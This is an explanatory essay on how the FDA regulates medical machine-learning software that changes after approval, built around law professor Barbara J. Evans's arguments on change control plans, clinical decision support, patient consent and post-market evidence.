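# Barbara J. Evans on regulating medical algorithms that change after approval

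## How the FDA oversees medical software that changes after approval

Barbara J. Evans is a professor of law at the University of Florida who writes on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should oversee medical software built with machine learning. Evans argues that some medical software needs FDA review, but that review alone cannot make the software safe. Software that keeps changing after the FDA has examined it is the hardest to review, and the agency has been building a scheme for overseeing such software since 2019.

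### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The scheme began with software as a medical device (SaMD), meaning stand-alone software with a medical purpose, such as a program that checks chest X-rays for a misplaced feeding tube. The FDA's April 2019 discussion paper on software changes, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, placed such products on a spectrum. It runs from locked algorithms, which give the same output for the same input until their maker changes them, to adaptive (or continuously learning) algorithms, whose behaviour changes in use as they learn from new data. An adaptive algorithm may give different answers for the same heart tracing in January and June.

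Adaptation has two stages. In the learning stage, the algorithm changes how it responds to new cases, and in the updating stage, the new version reaches users. A company that gathers a year of hospital data, retrains its model, tests it and ships the result is selling a locked product with periodic updates. A product that retrains itself overnight in each hospital and installs the result without human review is fully adaptive. Much of what follows applies to both, although the second is much harder to supervise.

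US device law predates these products and offers three main routes to market. Premarket approval, the most demanding, is for high-risk devices. The maker must show reasonable assurance that the specific product is safe and effective, generally with at least one prospective trial. For 510(k) clearance, the maker needs to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for novel devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. Most AI devices come through 510(k), according to the book chapter *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2022). A chain of predicates can link dissimilar devices. In the chapter's example, the chain for a program cleared in 2018 to help diagnose liver and lung cancer goes back to cardiac imaging software from 1998,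 and through that to devices on sale before 1976.

Each route ends in a decision about a finished product, and a later change can reopen that decision. The maker of a 510(k) device must file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use. A device with premarket approval needs a supplemental application for changes that affect safety or effectiveness. These rules suit a hip implant that engineers redesign every few years better than they suit machine learning. The FDA expected many changes to machine learning software to involve retraining on new data or altering the model's architecture, and under its existing guidance those changes would require a new review. A maker that retrained its model every month might have to file twelve submissions a year, and a product that updates continuously has no settled version to submit.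 Makers can avoid this problem by freezing, or "locking", the algorithm before sale, and the AI software that the FDA had allowed onto the market by 2019 was typically locked.

### The 2019 proposal

The FDA's answer was to review the first version of the software together with the manufacturer's plan for changing it. If the agency accepted the plan, the manufacturer could later make the changes described there without a new submission. The agency had already accepted such plans for several genetic sequencing tests.

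The FDA began by sorting changes into three kinds. A performance change affects how well the software works without altering its inputs or intended use, as when a maker retrains a mammography program on more images from the same population and it detects more suspicious lesions. An input change alters the data the algorithm takes in. A maker might adapt a program to work with another company's CT scanners, or add blood-oxygen readings to software that diagnoses an irregular heartbeat from heart rate. A change in intended use alters what the software's output is for, or which patients and conditions it covers. Examples include moving from "an aid in diagnosis" to a definitive diagnosis and extending a program for adults to children. One update can involve more than one kind of change.

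Intended use matters so much because it determines the software's level of risk. The FDA borrowed a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators coordinate their rules. The grid sorts software into four categories, from I (lowest risk) to IV, based on how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software informs care, drives it, or itself treats or diagnoses.

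The plan itself, which the FDA named a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), had two parts in the 2019 version. The SaMD pre-specifications state what may change. They draw a "region of potential changes" around the original product. The algorithm change protocol states how the maker will make and test each change, and covers four matters:

- **Data management:** how the maker will collect new data, decide on the correct answer for each case, and keep test data apart from training data.
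- **Retraining:** which parts of the algorithm may change, and what result triggers a full evaluation.
- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, the statistical plan and the targets a new version must reach, with precautions against reusing the same test data so often that the results lose their meaning.
- **Updating:** how new versions reach users, whether every site gets the same one, and how users learn what has changed.

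The plan is part of the FDA's four principles for total product lifecycle oversight, which covers development, review before sale, updates and performance in use. First, makers should have sound quality systems and follow good machine learning practice. Second, products that need review before sale should get it, and that review can include the maker's plan for changes. Third, makers should manage risk as they carry out each change, and monitor the device. Fourth, they should tell users and the FDA what they have changed and how the product performs in real use.

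In the discussion paper's intensive care example, software reads a patient's electrocardiogram, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects the onset of physiological instability. The software is in category III because it drives care in a critical condition. The maker's pre-specifications include cutting the false-alarm rate while keeping or raising sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the software detects. In the first scenario, the maker collects data according to the protocol, retrains the algorithm, and tests it on a separate dataset, where it gives fewer false alarms without losing sensitivity. The maker then updates the labelling, informs users and releases the new version with no further FDA review.

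In the second scenario, the maker retrains the software to improve its sensitivity, but sensitivity and false alarms stay the same. However, the new version is just as sensitive fifteen minutes before the patient becomes unstable, and the maker would like to sell it as a predictor. This is arguably the more valuable discovery, but it falls outside the plan. The protocol contained no methods for testing a forecast, and a warning about the next fifteen minutes means something different to a nurse from an alarm about the present. The FDA would want to review a new plan before the maker sells the software as a predictor.

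For changes beyond an agreed plan but within the same intended use, the agency suggested a "focused review" of the plan alone. It ruled out some larger changes, such as using a plan written for software that tracks how scars heal to turn the product into a melanoma detector. This approach applied only to software that needs FDA review before sale. Some software does not, including certain limited clinical decision support (CDS) software, which combines a patient's data with medical knowledge to advise on diagnosis or treatment.

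### From discussion paper to statute

The paper was not binding. The FDA described it as neither a draft guidance nor a statement of what it would expect, and warned that the full approach might need new powers from Congress. Manufacturers, industry associations and others had submitted more than one hundred comments by the time the comment period closed on 3 June 2019. JD Supra (2019), a legal news site, described varying support for the framework and many requests for clearer expectations. In January 2021 the agency issued an action plan in which it committed to developing the framework further.

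The 2019 proposal relied on the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which shifted attention from the product to the developer. The FDA would assess a company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence" and then rely on that assessment when overseeing its products. This approach is attractive for software that changes weekly because the company is more stable than its code. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that such an approach would require a change in the law.

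Congress did change the law three months later, but it took up the other idea. On 29 December 2022 it added section 515C, headed *Predetermined change control plans for devices* in the U.S. Code, to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker needs no supplemental application or new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The agency may require labelling, performance standards for the changes, and notification if the device does not work as the plan intended.

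Two provisions of the U.S. Code limit what a plan can do. Under the first, the FDA may approve a plan for a device with premarket approval "if the device remains safe and effective without any change". The natural reading is that the original version has to be good enough by itself, so a maker cannot sell a weak product on the promise that it will learn. Under the second, a company seeking 510(k) clearance may use as a predicate only the version of a device that existed before any changes under its plan. Without that rule, the long chains of equivalence described above could lengthen through versions that no reviewer had seen. A modified version can become a predicate once it has gone through its own clearance.

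### The guidance on change control plans

The FDA published a draft guidance under the new section in April 2023 and the final text on 4 December 2024. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA renamed the pre-specifications the "description of modifications" and the algorithm change protocol the "modification protocol". It added a third part, an impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. It also recommended that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. If the maker and the FDA cannot resolve problems with a plan, the FDA may still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

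The FDA became stricter about intended use. In 2019 it was willing to consider plans that extended a product to a new group of patients. Under its 2024 guidance, every planned change must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within its indications for use, which describe in more detail the condition and patients the device serves. The FDA set the limit on indications because it would find most changes to them difficult to judge in advance. A maker may still plan to tune the software for a subgroup of the patients it already covers.

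The intensive-care alarm example reappears with a more exact test. The retrained model must significantly reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original catches 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points. The new version passes on sensitivity if the test data rule out, at the chosen level of confidence, a true sensitivity below 88%. The test can therefore allow a small real loss of sensitivity in exchange for fewer false alarms. Comparing each update with the original device keeps these losses from adding up beyond the margin. If each update were compared only with its predecessor, five in a row could each lose almost two points and still pass, leaving sensitivity near 80%. Compared with the original, the second of them would already fail.

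That safeguard covers only what the protocol measures. The 2022 chapter on lifecycle regulation raises the broader worry that individually foreseen changes may add up to a divergence that nobody foresaw. It suggests regular audits or an authorisation that expires after, for example, five years.

Guidance does not bind makers, but an authorised plan has legal force. A significant change outside the plan, or one made by methods other than those in the protocol, will likely need a new submission. The FDA gives the example of ventilator software whose planned change no longer qualified because the maker had to test it with a different reference standard. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the statute, and the agency can then seek a seizure or an injunction.

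### Where the scheme stands in late 2026

The FDA's guidance on change control plans remains final. The version reissued in August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts. The FDA's wider lifecycle guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a January 2025 draft labeled "Not for implementation". It makes recommendations on design, documentation and risk management across a product's life. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finishing it as a second-tier priority. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it has since moved up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027.

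In August 2026, the FDA opened a second round of questions with a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The agency sought views on risk assessment, review before sale and monitoring afterwards. It received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

It is hard to establish whether the FDA has ever authorised a device that learns continuously in use. As of April 2019 it had not, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2019). In its 2024 guidance, the agency expressly covers updates that software installs automatically, but says only that it "will consider" plans for them. It advises makers to limit the range of automatic updates and urges them to talk to its staff beforehand. The guidance's worked examples are all hypothetical. Public summaries of cleared devices do not resolve the question,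 because *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* found that they did not disclose whether an algorithm was locked or adaptive. One manufacturer described its image-management system as "adaptive" on its website, but the FDA's summary of the product did not mention this.

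## What Evans thinks FDA review can and cannot secure

Evans has written little about software that keeps learning after it goes on sale. Her most direct statement is a short passage in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, a 2022 book chapter written with the law professor Frank Pasquale. They argued that continuously learning software would need built-in limits to stop it from changing in harmful ways, and that the FDA had "not explained how it will (or whether it can) ensure such restraints".

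The chapter appeared nine months before Congress wrote change control plans into the statute. Evans and Pasquale do not discuss such plans, so it is an inference that the plans answer part of their question. When a company tests a retrained model before releasing it, the test lets a person stop a bad version. Software that installs its own updates needs a restraint in its code, perhaps a rule that restores the last tested version whenever accuracy falls. The hypothetical examples in the FDA's guidance do not show whether such a rule would work in a hospital.

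The problem may not have arisen yet. In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026), a legal scholar at Ohio State University, writes that all current medical AI models are locked and that true continuous learning is an unsolved research problem. Kim cites no survey of products to support this.

Evans and Pasquale also doubted the FDA's capacity and expected its oversight of training data to be cursory. The agency was short of money, under political attack and unable to match what machine learning experts could earn elsewhere. Developers strongly opposed sharing their training data and offered at most summary figures, such as the number of patients and their conditions. If Evans and Pasquale are right, the same weakness recurs each time a maker retrains a product on new data.

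### The line in the Cures Act

Other limits on FDA review are legal. After the FDA and regulators abroad developed the idea of software as a medical device in 2013, the software industry feared broad regulation and asked Congress to clarify the law. Congress responded in December 2016 with section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act. Evans and Pasquale read it as starting from the assumption that CDS software helps people practise medicine and so falls outside the FDA's authority, with two exceptions.

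One exception covers software that processes medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. A program that highlights suspicious areas on a mammogram helps the radiologist, but it also helps the imaging machine function, and the FDA had regulated such programs for years. The other exception covers software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment without letting the clinician check the reasons. Under the statute, this exception depends on whether the maker intends the clinician to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on it.

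Evans and Pasquale treat this as a test of explainability. Hospitals, state licensing boards and the medical profession can police the software's use if a doctor can see why it recommends a drug and can disagree. Otherwise those bodies cannot, and Congress gave the job to the FDA.

The test is hard to apply because it depends on what the maker intends. Evans and Pasquale suggested two ways to apply it. The FDA could list features of an algorithm that count as evidence of explainability, or it could have physicians use the software and then ask whether they understood its advice. The agency did neither in its draft guidance of 2017 and 2019, which left two bad outcomes possible. If the FDA treated all but the simplest software as unexplainable, developers would gain nothing by making their products clearer. If it took developers at their word, they could escape FDA review by labelling a product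 as intended for independent review, even if no one could review it. Evans and Pasquale looked to lawsuits to prevent the second outcome.

The statute has two further consequences for software that changes, though Evans and Pasquale do not draw them. Change control plans exist only for devices, so the maker of exempt software can retrain it every week without one, and the FDA reviews none of the versions. An update can also turn exempt software into a device, as when a maker replaces a published scoring rule with a neural network whose reasoning no clinician can follow.

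### Looking under the streetlight

Evans had already made a broader argument about why so much of this work goes to the FDA. In *The Streetlight Effect*, a 2020 essay on genetics, she suggested that policymakers give a problem to an agency that already exists and seems competent, even if it has no power over the people whose actions cause most of the concern. She compared them to the drunk man in an old parable who drops a key on one side of the street but looks for it on the other, under a streetlamp, because the light is better there.

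Evans used genetic tests of doubtful quality as an example. Regulators can try to stop poor results from leaving the laboratory, or they can try to stop clinicians from misusing them. Federal policy has relied heavily on the first approach. Yet a healthy person with a false and frightening result can have unnecessary surgery only if a clinician agrees to perform it. Two federal advisory reports, from 1997 and 2000, recommended more FDA oversight of genetic tests but included little on how state medical regulators should prepare for them. Evans wanted both approaches, including a standard of care for patients with an unconfirmed result and no symptoms.

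In the essay, Evans applies the same reasoning to software. Some genetic software turns a sequencing machine's raw signals into a list of a person's variants. This software helps a device, and Evans accepts that the FDA should regulate it. Other software interprets what the variants mean for the person's health, as laboratory staff and doctors do. In its 2019 draft guidance, the FDA claimed authority over this second kind too, partly because it did not expect clinicians to be able to evaluate the basis for the software's recommendations. Evans replied that software drawing on public databases and published research is not a black box just because checking it takes time. In her view, if clinicians cannot follow the genetics literature, device rules can do little to fix that problem with the medical workforce.

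This reply is strong for software that looks things up but weaker for a neural network. A clinician can open a public database but cannot get an explanation from millions of learned parameters. The essay is also more cautious than its title, since Evans calls the streetlight effects "possible" and leaves readers to judge them. There are good reasons to reuse an old framework, including trained staff, a predictable regulator and the cost of building a new agency. In another example from the essay, Evans concluded that Congress had been right to put genetic information under the existing medical privacy rule.

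### Against "AI exceptionalism"

By 2024 Evans was criticizing AI policy as a whole. She wrote a symposium abstract, *The Challenges of Regulating Information as Medicine* (2024), with Azra Bihorac, a research dean at the University of Florida, and Eric Rosenthal, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School. They argued against "AI exceptionalism", by which they mean the view that AI poses unique and novel risks that regulators must address urgently. They think this urgency leads agencies to claim powers they lack and to apply old rules to things those rules fit badly. They argue that the risks and benefits of an AI tool depend heavily on where and how people use it, so it needs close oversight at the point of use, which central agencies designed in the twentieth century are poorly equipped to provide.

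Evans and colleagues present the dispute as one over whether a federal agency or the medical profession decides if information is good enough for a doctor to use. If software's advice to a doctor is information, then a rule that blocks the advice may restrict speech, which raises a First Amendment issue. They argue that the FDA cannot avoid this issue by calling information a product, or by setting aside *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. They still think the FDA can oversee medical software effectively within these limits, and that Congress's division of labour in the Cures Act is workable and seems constitutional.

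It is uncertain how far courts would accept this. Evans and Pasquale noted in their 2022 chapter that courts had never found constitutional limits on the FDA's power to regulate physicians' activities. The newer argument therefore depends on extending recent speech cases to software.

Evans and colleagues also objected that the FDA's 2022 final guidance on CDS software departed from Congress's scheme. Evans had petitioned the agency in July 2023 to withdraw the guidance as an unconstitutional restriction on physicians' professional speech, according to her curriculum vitae (2025). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that other critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, said the FDA had added conditions that the statute did not contain.

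On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Under the new guidance, the agency will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other statutory criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". In one of the guidance's examples, software that predicts heart disease can be exempt if it estimates long-term risk from established data such as smoking history and blood pressure, but it becomes a device if it predicts an imminent event, according to AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

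Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the revision as incremental, which seems right for the purposes of Evans's argument. The FDA has promised restraint in some cases, but it keeps its authority over them and can later withdraw the promise. Software must still meet the criterion on independent review, which Evans and colleagues found hardest to apply.

### Four ways to see medical AI

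Two years later, the same three researchers compared four models of what a regulator of clinical decision support software is regulating, in *Reconceiving Safety Regulation for AI and ML Medical Software* (Evans, Rosenthal and Bihorac, 2026). The comments below on software updates are inferences, because the article's abstract does not mention updates or change control plans.

Under the first model, software counts as a medical device, and device regulators have the task of making it safe. Evans and colleagues object that this neglects the physicians, nurses, administrators and medical-practice regulators who also have to make AI-enabled care safe. A change control plan belongs to this model because it is an agreement between the maker and the FDA.

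In the second model, AI-enabled care is a complex system of people and machines, and the regulator's main task is to encourage "slack" where the two interact, meaning buffers, redundancies and checks that give people a chance to step in when the software goes wrong. For an update, this might mean running the old and new versions side by side for a month, or letting a ward go back to the old one. Evans and colleagues say that Congress favoured this model in the Cures Act but that nobody has put it into practice successfully.

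The third model comes from an old doctrine against the corporate practice of medicine, which in many states bars companies from controlling doctors' clinical decisions. The danger in this model is that a software developer overrides or corrupts a physician's independent judgment. For example, if a vendor's update lowers the threshold at which its software recommends a scan, thousands of doctors may start ordering more scans although no doctor chose the new threshold.

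In their last model, Evans and colleagues compare AI tools to intelligent agents that are "colonizing" health care and threatening its "indigenous humans," meaning patients, professionals and administrators. They conclude that protecting the safety, culture and values of health care may require reforms that go far beyond reusing twentieth-century frameworks. The metaphor draws attention to a gradual loss of control that regulators could easily miss when they review one product at a time, but it gives them little help in deciding what to allow.

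This is hard to reconcile fully with the 2024 abstract, in which Evans and colleagues criticised the belief that AI poses novel risks requiring urgent intervention. In 2026 they write of "the novel risks AI poses in clinical care" and compare AI to a colonising power. In both texts they hold that stretching device law is a mistake and that much of the work belongs to people close to the patient. Evans had also accepted in 2020 that special laws are justified when a technology really poses exceptional problems. The best reading is that Evans's view of who should oversee medical AI has stayed the same, while Evans and colleagues now consider the technology stranger than they did in 2024.

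### One update in two hospitals

The FDA's intensive-care alarm provides a test of the case for oversight at the point of use. The figures are invented, and the reasoning is inferred from Evans's position. Suppose the maker retrains the alarm under an authorised plan. The old version caught 90 of every 100 episodes of instability. The new one catches 89, with half as many false alarms, and the test data show that the loss is within the plan's two-point margin. The update passes, and the maker sends it to every hospital.

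At the first hospital, nurses used to respond in time to 80% of true alarms, because so many alarms were false. With the quieter version they respond in time to 90%, and they catch 80 episodes in time, up from 72. The second hospital starts from the same figures, but its managers cut night staff because the alarm is quieter. Nurses there now respond in time to 70% of true alarms, and the number of episodes they catch in time falls from 72 to 62. The plan's test cannot detect this difference between the hospitals, because it measures the algorithm and the difference comes from staffing.

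Local oversight can also miss small declines in performance. A hospital with 100 episodes a year could not tell whether the alarm's sensitivity had slipped from 90% to 88%, because chance alone typically moves the yearly figure by about three points. A maker or regulator with data from many hospitals could detect the drop. The example therefore supports adding local oversight to central review, as Evans proposed for genetic tests in 2020, rather than replacing one with the other.

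### Critics who want more from regulators

Four scholars at Harvard and the business school INSEAD made a similar point in response to the FDA's discussion paper. In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) consider the version of the alarm that sounds fifteen minutes before the patient becomes unstable. Nurses may start to doubt and ignore this alarm, even though it looks like an improvement, because it sounds well before they can see any trouble. Gerke and colleagues also cite research on mammography software in which doctors performed no better with the software than without it, and in some ways worse.

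Unlike Evans, Gerke and colleagues want the FDA to widen its view from the product to the whole system around it. In the full version of their proposal, the agency might authorise software for one hospital at a time, after examining the hospital's staffing, training, workflow and insurers' payment rules, and then revisit the decision as those change. They concede that today's regulators lack the expertise, resources and political support to do this. It would also require the FDA to begin regulating medical practice, which it has long avoided. They instead recommend smaller steps, such as testing how real clinical teams react to the software, requiring makers to train users, and inspecting how hospitals use it. The FDA has already required the maker of software that screens for diabetic eye disease to provide a training programme. This is a difficulty for Evans's position, because it shows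 that the agency can influence what happens at the bedside through the conditions it sets for the product.

Others think the FDA has yet to do its traditional job properly. *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* calls for prospective premarket trials that measure outcomes patients care about, with requirements proportional to risk. In return, the FDA and manufacturers would draw up an industry-wide "safe harbor" list of changes that software could make in real time without necessarily needing a new review. But a change could qualify on the manufacturer's own assurance that it poses no safety risk, which is the proposal's weak point.

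The case for better evidence before sale has since grown stronger. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 24% had no clinical performance study. Only 8% of the studies were prospective and 2% were randomised trials. Some of the limits Evans sees in FDA review may therefore come from what the agency has chosen to ask for, and its recent moves do not suggest that it will ask for more. The FDA withdrew its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device the day after it revised the CDS guidance, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

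Kim argues that medical AI should not be regulated as a device at all. Engineers write ordinary software to carry out steps they have chosen, whereas a machine learning model is a set of statistical relationships that emerges from training. Kim compares judging such a model as a software function to judging a drug by the safety of its capsule. Of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list, 1,195 were cleared through the 510(k) pathway and only 16 were in the highest risk class. Software that analyses snoring and software that assesses strokes are both in the middle risk class. Kim also sees lifecycle oversight as a retreat from preventing harm to correcting it afterwards, and doubts that the FDA is good at correcting it. Kim proposes regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a new FDA centre for it.

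Part of this argument applies to retraining. The same training data can produce many different neural networks, depending on the order of the data and the training method, and nobody can predict a network's behaviour from its design. A retrained model therefore needs its own tests, much as a new machine would. A change control plan requires such tests, but only on the measures the maker chose in advance. Drug-style review of every version would be more thorough, but it would bring back the repeated submissions that the plans were meant to avoid. It also would not answer Evans's main objection, because a new federal centre would be no closer than the old one to what happens on a hospital's night shift.

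## The evidence needed once software is in use

When the FDA accepts a plan for changing software, it authorises versions that nobody has built yet. The data used to retrain and test later versions often come from patients treated after the product goes on sale. Even a locked algorithm needs checking against such data, because it may become less accurate if a hospital starts serving older patients or buys a different scanner. For that reason, the FDA's lifecycle principles include monitoring software in real use.

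Evans had reached a similar view of drugs by 2010. In 2007, Congress had given the FDA new powers to gather evidence and make decisions about drugs after approval, and Evans called this the most profound reworking of drug regulation in half a century. She argued that lawyers had misunderstood how much a trial before approval can prove. The new law relied instead on large observational studies that draw on linked networks of health records.

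Much of this carries over to software, though that is an inference, and updates complicate the comparison. Evidence about a drug accumulates for years because its molecule stays the same, but after each update to an algorithm, some of the evidence has to be gathered again. If a network of hospitals sees 1,200 relevant patients a year and the maker updates the software every month, each version is used for about 100 patients before the next one replaces it.

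### Consent and the missing patients

*Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them* (2023) discusses data quality and criticizes the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding White House statement of October 2022. The White House wanted developers to "seek your permission" before using people's data, and it wanted AI systems to be safe, effective and fair. Evans argues that in medicine the consent rule could undermine those other aims. Safety depends on broad access to good data while developers build and validate a tool and while regulators oversee its performance in real use. Fairness depends on having data about everyone the tool serves, in order to check how well it works for them.

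Requiring consent shrinks the dataset, but it does more harm by causing selection bias, the error that arises when the people in a dataset differ from the people the software will serve. According to Evans, researchers have known for over twenty years that people who agree to secondary use of their health data differ medically from those who refuse, and newer evidence suggests that they differ demographically too. Many people have sound reasons to refuse. Some people of colour have had bad experiences with medical research. Immigrants may fear deportation if the data leak, and women may fear prosecution over gynaecological care now that the Supreme Court has ended the constitutional right to abortion.

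Evans acknowledges that consent explains only part of the problem. People who cannot get health care leave no records to use, with or without permission. Developers also trained many of today's tools disproportionately on men of European ancestry. Anonymity rules can make matters worse by removing details, such as home zip codes, that would help reveal who is missing. Waiving consent would remove one source of bias, but Evans does not estimate how large that source is and leaves the question to empirical work.

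### Duties of care in place of consent

Evans would rather place the burden on whoever handles the data. She draws on the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who proposed that companies running algorithms be "information fiduciaries", with a duty to act in the interests of the people whose data they hold. Medicine has worked roughly this way since Hippocrates. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal rule on medical records, creates 27 legal pathways for using or sharing a patient's data, 22 of which require no consent. Hospitals need such pathways to track epidemics, arrange organ transplants and enforce standards of care.

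Her case against consent is partly practical. Someone who arrives at a clinic in pain will agree to almost any use of data that seems to help their treatment. Outside the clinic, people agree to terms without reading them. In one survey that Evans cites, 97% of Americans recalled consenting to a company's privacy policy, but only 9% reported reading it. Refusing may not protect a person's privacy either, because an algorithm trained on similar people can infer what they withheld.

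A hospital that leaks records can lose its licence, its accreditation and its place in Medicare. But AI tools also bring software vendors and information service companies into a patient's treatment, and Evans points out that these companies do not owe patients the fiduciary duties that clinicians owe. Software that changes probably widens this gap in duties, since its vendor needs a continuing supply of patient data. Evans calls for reforms to state law and professional norms to close the gap, but does not draft them.

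Evans quotes an opposing view from Franklin Miller, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health. Miller accepts that asking for consent can bias a study or make it impossible, but denies that this is in itself a valid ethical reason to waive consent. Evans thinks this position would sacrifice scientific validity. She also argues that a society can consent collectively through its legislature, as it does with traffic signals that bind every driver.

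The traffic analogy is persuasive when data is used to check whether a product already in use is harming people, but less so when it is used to help a company build its next version. By Evans's own reasoning, the case for using data without consent weakens as the purpose becomes less important or the benefit less certain, and she does not say where commercial retraining falls on that scale. Lawmakers would also have to bind vendors to duties of care before removing the right to refuse. Otherwise, the immigrant who fears deportation, and who has the most to lose from a leak, would have neither protection.

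### An update that helps most patients

Evans describes gathering training data as a positive-sum game. She writes that adding data about women to a tool trained mostly on men makes it better for women and no worse for men, assuming the data are of equal quality. That may be true of adding data about a neglected group, but it is not safe to assume that updates in general leave no group worse off. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 patients with a disease belong to group A and 100 to group B. The software originally detects the disease in 80% of each group. After an update, it detects 84% of cases in group A and 60% in group B.

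| | Patients with the disease | Detected before the update | Detected after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 720 | 756 |
| Group B | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 816 |

Total detections rise by 16, but group B loses 20. This could happen if most of the new training data came from group A and the maker tuned a single model to do well on average. A change control plan that set a target only for overall sensitivity would allow the update. A plan with a separate target for each group would block it, if the test included enough people from group B.

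Requiring consent could hide the loss from anyone who checked later. Suppose that 80% of group A but only half of group B agree to let a monitoring team use their records. The team then has 720 people from group A and 50 from group B. Chance alone could move the estimate for group B by about 14 percentage points in either direction, compared with 10 points if all 100 had taken part. Suppose also that the software detects the disease in 38 of the 50 who agreed and only 22 of the 50 who refused. The team would measure a detection rate of 76% in group B, close to the original 80%, when the true rate is 60%. A larger study with the same pattern of refusals would have a smaller margin of error but would still overestimate the detection rate.

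Frequent updates make the check even harder. In the network where each version handles about 100 patients, only about ten of them would be from group B.

In their 2024 abstract, Evans and colleagues noted that an AI tool may perform quite differently on one person's data than on another's, and asked, without answering, whether such tools are "custom devices". US device law defines a custom device as one built to meet the special needs of a particular doctor or patient. Such devices are exempt from premarket approval, and a maker may supply no more than five of a given type a year. Software that runs in hundreds of hospitals does not fit that description, and treating it as custom would free it from review when it most needs checking. The question is more useful as a reason not to rely on average performance. A patient in group B gains nothing from the 816, and a regulator who wants to know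 whether the product is safe for that patient needs results for similar people.

### What reports and recalls can detect

The FDA's main source of evidence on devices in use is a database of adverse events, to which manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, chiefly a machine that identifies microbes and an app-based blood glucose monitor. The makers of those two products may be more diligent about reporting. Most of the other devices have almost no reports. The database also does not record how often hospitals use a device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports.

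The reports also lack detail. Babic and colleagues found that none gave the location of the event, which matters, as the example of the alarm in two hospitals showed. They also found that 73% did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices overall. In both reports classified as deaths, the family did not link the death to the device.

Even with better form-filling, it would be hard to tell from a single error whether software is defective, as Babic (2024) explained in *Comment on "The Regulation of Medical AI"*. A broken heart stent is obviously defective, but when a program gives an X-ray a 30% probability of showing a fracture and the bone turns out to be broken, it is hard to say that anything malfunctioned. In group B in the example above, the software missed 20 of 100 cases before the update and misses 40 afterwards. Each miss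 looks like the ones doctors already expected, so only a comparison of the rates would reveal the change.

Recalls are somewhat clearer evidence. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found that makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k). The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year and specialty.

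A later study gives weaker support for that link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the 903 AI devices from the review of clinical studies mentioned earlier and found that 43 (4.8%) had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but the difference became uncertain once the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices. Where the public documents did not show whether a study existed, the estimated risk of recall at any given time was 1.39 times as high as for devices with a study, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

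Ren and colleagues also found that the most common problem among recalled devices, reported for 12 of the 43, was that people had not used the product as its maker expected. This fits Evans's view that much of the danger arises at the point of use. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware but only 2.1% of stand-alone software. Stand-alone software may be safer, or its failures may be harder to see. A maker can also replace a bad version with a routine update, and Lee and colleagues left out updates that the maker did not label as recalls. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of the radiology AI devices authorised by the FDA had received new software versions.

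In 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. This will require comparing the software's answers with patients' eventual diagnoses, for each software version and patient group, not just counting incidents. That comparison depends on the broad access to records that Evans wants.

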